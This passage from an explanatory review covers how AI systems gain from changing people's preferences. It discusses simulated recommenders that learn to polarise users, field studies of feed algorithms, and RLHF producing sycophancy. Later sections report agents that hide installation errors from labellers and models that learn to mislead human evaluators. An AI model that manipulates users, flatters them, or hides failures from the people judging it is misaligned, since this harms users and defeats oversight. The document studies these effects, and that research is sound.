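*Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm does at least as well by minimising this total error as by training only on past data, because it can steer people towards more predictable behaviour. This is true almost by definition, since the model with the lowest total error can't do worse than any other. The result doesn't show that the gain is large, which depends on how far the firm can change what people do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with a lot of this power can steer people towards whatever is more profitable, which may not be what is most predictable.

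Changing people can also make them harder to learn about. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies models whose predictions change the behaviour of both the people in the training sample and the wider population. In data on job seekers, assigning more of them to job training weakened the guarantee that what the model had learned from the sample would hold for the population, though the predictions did not necessarily get worse. The digest example assumes that the assistant knows exactly what its influence will do, but a real system may be less sure about people after changing them than before.

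### Costly, weak or welcome influence

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, disputes Russell's claim, arguing that it is hard to make people more predictable. Its author expects any gain current algorithms get from doing so to be small compared with random noise and with the clicks they can get by serving people's existing tastes.

Theorem 1 shows that a lasting advantage eventually outweighs any one-off loss if the system plans far enough ahead, which partly answers the point about the loss. When influence is weak, the system must plan further ahead, but influence can still be worthwhile. Suppose a conspiracy video converts Bob only 10% of the time, the system can tell whether it worked, and it gives up after one failure. The attempt still loses 110 compared with doing nothing. Success gains 90 at every remaining step, so the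 expected gain is 9 per remaining step. With 13 steps in total, 12 remain after the attempt and the expected gain is 108, which is less than the loss. With 14 steps it is 117, so influence becomes worthwhile at 14 steps instead of three. Whether real recommenders can influence people at a small enough loss, and plan far enough ahead, is an empirical question.

The forum post also argues that an algorithm can make behaviour more predictable without changing preferences. If YouTube introduces someone to a new channel, she may reliably watch its later videos, but perhaps she would always have liked them. This doesn't count as influence if θ covers only her underlying tastes. Carroll and colleagues let θ cover beliefs too, so learning about the channel could count, though few people would object to it.

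In the forum discussion *What's the actual evidence that AI marketing tools are*, a commenter distinguishes systems that deliberately modify preferences to make them easier to predict from systems whose users change as a by-product of better predictions. Only the first kind has an instrumental control incentive, though the second may still have an influence incentive. The commenter thinks the difference matters for what a system will do when new options become available, because a system that benefits from the change itself can be expected to use new ways of changing preferences.

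A person can end up happy with influence they might have objected to beforehand, which makes it look harmless. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than encouraging healthy habits would. Alice goes back to eating badly and is truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, but at the start she might have found it horrifying and manipulative.

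Diana's approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, because the influence produced it. Bob would also approve once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Diana's earlier objections don't settle the matter either, since she later welcomes the nudges she objected to. Carroll and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge which influence is legitimate.

A reward function in a DR-MDP evaluates actions and their results, but it can't directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another, which people often care about. Diana might be glad that she came to enjoy exercise and still object if the trainer had tricked her into it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes explicitly, which would make it easier to represent a person's autonomy.

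## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems are the most studied case of influence incentives because they infer people's tastes from behaviour that their own recommendations have shaped. A user can click only on what the system shows her. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign induced and changed the mix of content in users' feeds, and the users stayed more engaged after the campaign ended. The paper suggests that platforms could also use such campaigns to discover users' existing tastes. Click data alone may not be enough to tell whether a platform has discovered a taste or helped to create it.

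Experiments with real users mostly test whether recommendations shift people's preferences, not whether a system learned to shift them because this increased its reward. The clearest demonstrations of such learning come from simulations, where researchers decide how the simulated users' preferences change.

### Preferences outside the click record

Kasirzadeh and Evans model a recommender that sees only which posts it has recommended and which ones the user clicked on. Suppose two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's preferences, and recommendations can change it. This gives the causal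 diagram two kinds of path:

recommendation → click record → reward

recommendation → hidden preferences → later click record → later reward

Designers want the recommender to use the first path. The second allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans then define two terms:

- User tampering is **learnable** if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences, meaning that it can change them and that doing so would increase its expected reward.
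- A recommender **exploits** user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

The second definition excludes side effects. A recommender whose political posts make users more partisan isn't exploiting user tampering if it would have learned to show the same posts in a world where they changed nobody's mind.

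Kasirzadeh and Evans call a recommender's influence on its users' preferences tampering with transitions, as opposed to tampering with the reward function. In their model, the reward function is explicit and fixed at 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. The user's preferences determine how likely a click is, so they are part of the transition function, the rule for what happens after each action. Most solutions to reward tampering don't transfer, partly because reward tampering leaves the intended reward unchanged, while a recommender can change the preferences themselves.

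### A simulated recommender that learns to polarise

To test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time it picks a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
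|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, she becomes more likely to click on left-wing posts later, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing posts after seeing left-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. They set the maximum because it seemed unrealistic for a user to click on every post from her own side.

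A recommender can get more clicks by polarising a user. If it shows a strong-left user 30 left-wing posts, and she clicks on each with probability 0.4, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose each right-wing post makes her 10% more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Seven right-wing posts are enough to reach that maximum. If the recommender shows those first and 23 left-wing posts afterwards, it can expect 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks.

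The recommender learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state and provably converges towards the optimal policy. Commercial systems tend to use neural networks, but a neural network might have converged on a good, harmless policy even if tampering would have yielded more reward. Each training episode began with a randomly chosen user, whose type the recommender had to infer from her clicks.

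Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. **Profiling.** For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing posts to find out what the user liked.
2. **Polarising.** In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although she rarely clicked on them.
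3. **Satisfying.** In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which she was now more likely to click on.

It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not simply learned to push everyone towards one side. It kept to the initial preferences of centrists, whom the polarisation rule doesn't affect. The same three phases appeared with user types that were absent from training, including more extreme partisans and partisans who rarely clicked on centrist posts. Retraining the recommender several times gave much the same policy.

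Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple baseline that recommends posts at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to the source with the best click rate. It earned a similar reward without the polarising strategy. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the unsafe policy even though a safer one was almost as good. The result also means that tampering gained the recommender little in this simulation. The baseline isn't entirely harmless, since a left-wing user can expect to see about three right-wing posts during the ten random recommendations.

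The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find a polarising strategy if one exists and would increase the algorithm's reward. It can't show that one exists on real platforms, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves. They describe their environment as highly abstracted and recommend more realistic simulations, with more varied content and with users whose preferences also change for outside reasons.

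### Estimating shifts before deployment

A platform would ideally find out how a new recommender might change its users before releasing it. In their 2022 work on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues estimate this from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. They train a neural network to predict a user's next preferences, u, from her history. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the training uses her next choice instead:

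P(next choice | history, options) = Σᵤ P(next choice | u, options) · P(u | history)

The first factor on the right is an assumed rule for how preferences produce choices, and the second is the network's prediction of those preferences. The network learns to predict preferences that make the recorded choices likely. To evaluate a new recommender, the researchers simulate each user's future. The recommender offers some options, and the researchers sample a choice from the model, add it to the history and repeat.

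Carroll and colleagues then need a baseline to compare these futures with. Ideally, it would be how people's preferences would develop if they had access to all content and could process it without help. No such data exist, so they use the preferences people would develop if a recommender showed them random content. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts" and treat them as an approximation of what would happen without a recommender. They argue that large departures from these shifts deserve a closer look, but don't claim that all other shifts are bad.

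The researchers also simulated the users, because testing the method required observing users' true preferences. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. They choose less randomly when they have particular preferences, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The simulation therefore has a built-in reward for making users more predictable.

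Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer horizon. They also trained a long-horizon recommender with a penalty for unwanted shifts. Its objective gave equal weight to the engagement its content would get under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and her natural preferences. The scores were as follows, with small rounding differences in the totals:

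| Preferences used to score the content | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its content had almost no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. It moved most users' preferences to one small region, far from where they had started. The myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. A system can therefore shift preferences without planning to, and shortening its horizon doesn't necessarily prevent this.

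With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to their initial state and natural course. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, to below the myopic recommender's level. The penalised recommender's high total is weak evidence that it is better, because it was the only one of the three trained to maximise that total. Whether the change in preferences is worth the lost engagement depends on how much one values a person's initial and natural preferences.

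In practice, a platform would have to train the recommender on the learned model of its users. This worked nearly as well in the simulation. The penalised recommender scored a total of 15.52 by the users' true preferences, compared with 3.36 for one trained without the penalty. However, the learned model can overestimate a harmful recommender's score. It gave the original long-horizon recommender 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one.

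Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to influence preferences, and they cautioned that not all real settings would be like this. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Field experiments since then have measured whether social media feeds change people's attitudes, mostly about politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off for everyone else.

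Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

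Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users exposed to it began following conservative activists. They kept following these activists after switching to the chronological feed, so they continued to see the activists' posts. This may also help explain why researchers working with Meta found no effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. Removing an algorithm for three months won't necessarily reveal its lasting effects.

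The results from X are also limited, because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and the algorithm might affect other people differently.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how often people saw one type of post, rather than switching the whole algorithm on or off. A browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. One experiment moved these posts down the feed, and another added more of them.

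People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, and people who saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are small on the 0 to 100 scale, though Piccardi and colleagues equate each to at least three years of the long-term change in partisan feeling in the United States. The study doesn't establish how long the effects last.

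*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. The test compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives over six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible, ideologically varied sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

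Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if the platforms themselves adopted these rankings, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers. But the new rankings were designed to improve on the existing ones, and they could reduce polarisation that came from elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that the platforms' own algorithms had caused the polarisation.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years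 of use. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also warned that academic experiments can feasibly detect only effects above a certain size.

Some audits measure what people see instead of what they think. Hosseinmardi and Watts (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared bots that reproduced real people's viewing with bots that followed fixed rules, to separate the algorithm's effect from what users were already looking for. A co-author quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) concluded that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do. This suggests that users' own choices accounted for much of their partisan viewing,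 but it can't show whether earlier recommendations had shaped those choices.

Ranking may also change what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from engagement-ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users would largely miss this effect, because the treatment and control groups draw on the same supply of posts.

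### Whether changing people pays

The experiments on X are good evidence that what a feed shows can shift political attitudes, at least a little. They don't show that the algorithm learned to shift them because this increased engagement. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed people's views and raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but users may have found the selected posts more engaging from the start. To show that changing views was rewarded, researchers would need evidence that the change caused some of the later engagement.

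The available evidence gives little sign of a gain from polarising people. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, reposts or likes when they showed people more or fewer hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than other political posts. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced polarisation. They also increased daily time on X by 0.32 minutes, but decreased it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. These results don't rule out a gain from polarising people, which might be small or take years to appear, but they make it harder to assume one.

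A recommender may also show people divisive content because it misreads their behaviour. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* describes an audit of X by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who collected the feeds of 715 American users. Posts from accounts people followed generally reflected their stated values, while posts the algorithm recommended tended to conflict with them. Likes and reposts matched people's values, but people often replied to posts to disagree. If the algorithm treats those replies as a sign of interest, it will recommend more posts that people disagree with.

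According to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?*, replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had a disproportionate influence on the feed. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the replies caused the mismatch. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found a similar mismatch. When people chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-based feeds. In both cases, the recommender can benefit just by counting an angry reply as engagement, without changing anyone's preferences.

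Whether a real recommender has learned to change people also depends on how far ahead it plans. Stray and colleagues say that ranking algorithms largely choose the posts they predict will get clicks, views and other engagement. A system that plans only for the response to each post gains nothing from changing a user's later preferences, though it may still change them. However, Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, including notable work at YouTube and Meta.

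Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation suggests a more direct test. A platform could train one recommender on data that include its effects on users' later preferences, and another on a simulation that removes those effects. If only the first made recommendations that lost clicks at the time but got more clicks later because they had changed users' preferences, this would be strong evidence of user tampering. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension or pay people to switch settings, but they can't change what the platform's own recommender is trained to maximise.

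## What a fixed dataset removes and what it leaves

A recommender can gain from changing its users because their later clicks count towards its reward. With static feedback, a policy can't gain by changing the people who supplied the feedback, because nothing it writes during training alters the labels or the frozen reward model.

With a fixed dataset, the causal influence diagram has no path from the policy's responses to the labels or the labellers' preferences, so the policy has no instrumental control incentive on either. The learning process is also uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense, because the policy's actions cannot select a different reward function.

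This protection covers only the people who gave the labels, and only while the policy trains. If the responses they compared had already misled them, the reward model has learned from distorted judgements. A frozen reward model may also score a conversation partly by what the user says, which the policy can change. Even if the reward model accurately captures what someone wanted when she gave feedback, the system may keep serving that preference after she has dropped it.

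### Three frozen versions of the digest example

In the original example, digests were worth 10 to half of the readers, and analyses were worth 4 to the other half. Asking or pressing a reader subtracted 1 from the value, and asking had the highest average value, 6.

Suppose the developers freeze a reward model that gives each item its average value across all readers. A digest then scores 5 and an analysis scores 2 for every reader. The policy serves digests to everyone and earns 5. Asking or pressing readers would lower this to 4, because no answer could change which item scores higher. The policy therefore has no incentive to press readers, but also none to ask them, and half of them get nothing they value.

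A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons may not even give the higher score to the option that is better on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, readers who prefer digests choose them almost every time, and readers who prefer analyses choose them 98% of the time. If 55% of readers prefer analyses, digests win 46% of the comparisons, so analyses get the higher score. But serving analyses to everyone is worth 2.2 on average, compared with 4.5 for digests. Carroll and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, RLHF on pooled feedback amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often voters place them above the others. With two options, this is a majority vote, which ignores how much each side has to gain.

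Now suppose the frozen model reads the whole conversation and scores each item by the preference the reader has stated in it. If training includes her replies, pressing earns 9 and asking earns 6. Freezing the model doesn't remove the incentive to press, because the policy can still change the conversation that the model scores. The incentive disappears if each training episode covers a single response, as in the InstructGPT work, because the reader's reply then comes too late to affect the score.

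Finally, the developers could record each reader's preference at the start and score everything by that record. The policy then serves each reader according to her recorded preference and scores 10 or 4, for an average of 7. Pressing her would not raise the score, because her words no longer affect it.

| How the frozen model scores an item | Best policy | Score | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
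| By its average value to all readers | Serve digests to everyone | 5 | 5 |
| By what the reader says in the conversation | Press her, then serve digests | 9 | 4 |
| By her recorded preference | Serve what the record says | 7 | 7 while the record is accurate |

The record may go out of date. Suppose a reader is recorded as preferring digests, but after two days she comes to prefer analyses for reasons of her own. Over five days, the policy serves her five digests and earns 50 by the record, but they are worth only 20 by the preferences she has each day. Switching to analyses when her preference changed would have been worth 32, or 31 if the policy had to ask her once.

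### Initial reward and lock-in

A system scored by the record maximises the **initial reward**, which judges every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

U_IR = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Carroll and colleagues regard this as one possible description of reward modelling. For instance, developers might learn what a user of a therapy chatbot currently wants, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations, using that fixed model, R_θ₀, as the reward. The objective looks safe because later changes in the user's preferences cannot alter R_θ₀.

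One problem is lock-in, which means holding a person to preferences recorded earlier, even after she would have changed them. The term comes from "value lock-in", which usually describes advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society, but here it concerns one person and one system.

Lock-in can happen as a side effect. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences. Judged by that record, the system does best by always showing him conspiracy videos, even if he returns to his original views. Another video would then make him a conspiracy theorist again.

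In the cooking game, the robot gains from locking in the human's initial preferences. Suppose she starts out caring only about delivering plates. She passes the onions and realises that she could easily drop one into a pot on her way back, which would help the team's score. But delivering the onion would raise the weight she puts on onions from 0 to 0.5. She would then want to work with onions more often and would deliver fewer plates, which is worse by her initial preferences. The robot therefore stops her from reaching the pot, so that she never starts to like onions. A robot maximising real-time reward, by contrast, blocked the plates to make her like onions.

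A system that maximises the initial reward may also change the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he dislikes it. His initial preferences imply that the assistant should get him to become a poet and then keep encouraging him indefinitely, although he now values each step at −10.

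Every optimal policy changes Derek's preferences, so there is an influence incentive. There is no instrumental control incentive, because the assistant gains from the poetry and not from his dislike of it. His later feelings don't appear in the objective, so the best policy would be the same even if he came to value each step at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable, though they accept that readers may disagree. Someone might defend the assistant by arguing that Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy.

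That defence is harder to make in a second example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is less plausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his initial preferences, but by his new preferences the same result scores −5, because he is anxious and short of his target.

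### Final reward and the labeller's point of view

The **final reward** judges every step by the preferences the person has at the end:

U_FR = R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but the system can change the preferences they judge with. With real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is worthwhile only if the interaction lasts at least three steps. With final reward, one step is enough, because the video is worth 100 when judged by the views it leaves him with, while doing nothing is worth 10. In Derek's case, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. He ends up with his old ambition and approves in hindsight of a life he disliked while living it.

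In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF for language models resembles this objective. They treat each token, a word or part of a word, as one step. A labeller starts reading a response in a state of mind θ₀. Each token may change how she sees the response, and she judges the whole response in her final state of mind, θ_H. A response can therefore earn a better judgement by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding something.

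The person influenced here is the labeller, who may never use the finished product and is absent while the policy trains. But the reward model predicts how someone like her would judge a response after reading it, so training rewards the policy for writing text that would sway such a reader.

The argument belongs to a general comparison between reward modelling and objectives for changing preferences, which rests on three simplifying assumptions:

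- The situation being judged contains enough information to determine the state of mind of the person giving feedback.
- Different people's situations and states of mind change in the same way, so the system can learn from many people as if they were one.
- Training covers enough starting situations and states of mind for the policy to work with new people.

Ordinary labelling doesn't meet the first assumption, because a prompt and a response contain little information about the labeller. Carroll and colleagues instead suppose that every labeller returns to the same state of mind, θ₀, before reading each response, perhaps because all labellers follow the same guidelines. Training can then find the responses that score best on average, even though the policy never observes the labeller's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is a stretch to treat every token as possibly changing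 the labeller's preferences.

If the assumptions fail, the reward model mixes the judgements of different people in different states of mind, in proportions that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues expect this mixture to create influence incentives too, but less predictable ones. They therefore regard their simplified comparison as a favourable interpretation of current methods.

They also describe standard RLHF as having a horizon of one when a step is a whole turn of the conversation, because it maximises only the reward for the next response. The two descriptions are compatible, since the policy can still gain within a response by changing how the reader sees that response. Static feedback on single responses therefore removes the incentive to change what a user will want later, because no later reward counts, but leaves an incentive to impress whoever judges the answer.

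### Learning to agree with people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by confirming their beliefs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in language models and some evidence that RLHF contributes to it. A fixed dataset is enough for this to happen. If labellers slightly favour agreeable answers, the reward model learns that bias from their comparisons.

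Policy training can then amplify the bias. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting model is equally likely to give either, but labellers choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The policy that maximises the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty, multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ratio between the two answers is therefore

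exp(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, the policy gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time, as often as labellers chose it. With β = 0.1, the ratio of agreeable answers to other answers is about 58 to 1, so the policy gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time, even though labellers preferred the other answer in two out of five comparisons.

Paid labellers may be less susceptible to flattery than users, because an answer to someone else's question doesn't flatter them. Williams and colleagues suggest that people are especially likely to reward answers that support their own biases when they give feedback as users. Once deployed, a sycophantic model can still influence people by accident, for instance by reinforcing a mistaken belief they would otherwise have dropped.

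### Rewarding what looks good

Labellers can also reward the wrong behaviour because they can't see everything a system does. For instance, someone who rates a chatbot's answer may not have seen the web pages it used. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the labeller's preferences are fixed, so the system can affect her feedback but not what she wants.

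Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s. The labeller sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and expects the sequence to be worth G_obs(s). Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant, and the best policy is the one that looks best to her. She can make two kinds of error:

- overestimation, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
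- underestimation, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it looks better than a reference policy and increases the average overestimation. It shows **overjustification** if it reduces the average underestimation but is worth less than the reference policy. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal only according to RLHF must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy, provided that what happens fully determines what the labeller sees.

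The RLHF policy looks better than the truly optimal policy but is worth less, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. On average, that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻), so the RLHF policy must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both.

In the main example, an agent tries to install CUDA and can suppress the error messages. To see how the incentive to do so arises, suppose, using invented values, that success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0, and that the installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid one, she values the silent log at −0.6, much higher than the −5 she gives a log with an error message.

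Hiding errors therefore looks worth 2.7 on average to the labeller, although its true value is 0. Reporting them is worth 0.5, and the labeller values it correctly. RLHF would teach the agent to hide its errors unless the labeller put the probability that a silent log meant a hidden failure above 5/6.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and the default log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A labeller who suspects that the agent did nothing will underrate it. The agent then learns to produce a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. In simulations, trained agents switched between strategies where the theory predicted, except in four cases in the NumPy example.

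Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, since it learns from the same comparisons. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning method exact information about what the labeller could see and believed. In three of four simulated tests, this produced the optimal policy where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. Some information is missing from the comparisons altogether. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labeller's choices can't show how much she objects to that.

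### Evaluators who became worse at judging

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at fooling real people. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

For the question-answering task, the researchers trained a model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They had noticed that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests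 of their own. The programming result is therefore evidence about optimising against a weak check rather than learning from human comparisons.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from each dataset, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. Programmers could also write tests and run the code.

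| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by guessing randomly between the two answers. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so changes in accuracy don't affect it.

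Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One faulty program from after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

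Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible participants could not account for the result. The evaluators did not try less hard, either. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs produced after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

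The question-answering result shows that a policy can learn to write misleading answers even when its reward model is frozen. The policy couldn't change the earlier judgements and never interacted with the newly recruited evaluators during training, yet its answers misled them. The answers changed the evaluators' beliefs about which answers were correct, but not their preference for correct answers.

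The results come from two tasks with strict time limits, and from models with about seven billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have caught more errors, but a more capable model's errors might have been harder to spot.

### Beliefs about the system being trained

A label may also depend on something that neither response shows. Suppose a labeller compares two drives by a self-driving car, one along a cliff edge and the other on a longer, safer road. The cliff road is quicker, but it is the better choice only if the trained car can follow it without falling off. Her label therefore depends on how well she thinks the car can learn to drive.

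Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs change people's labels. Before labelling, one group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious.

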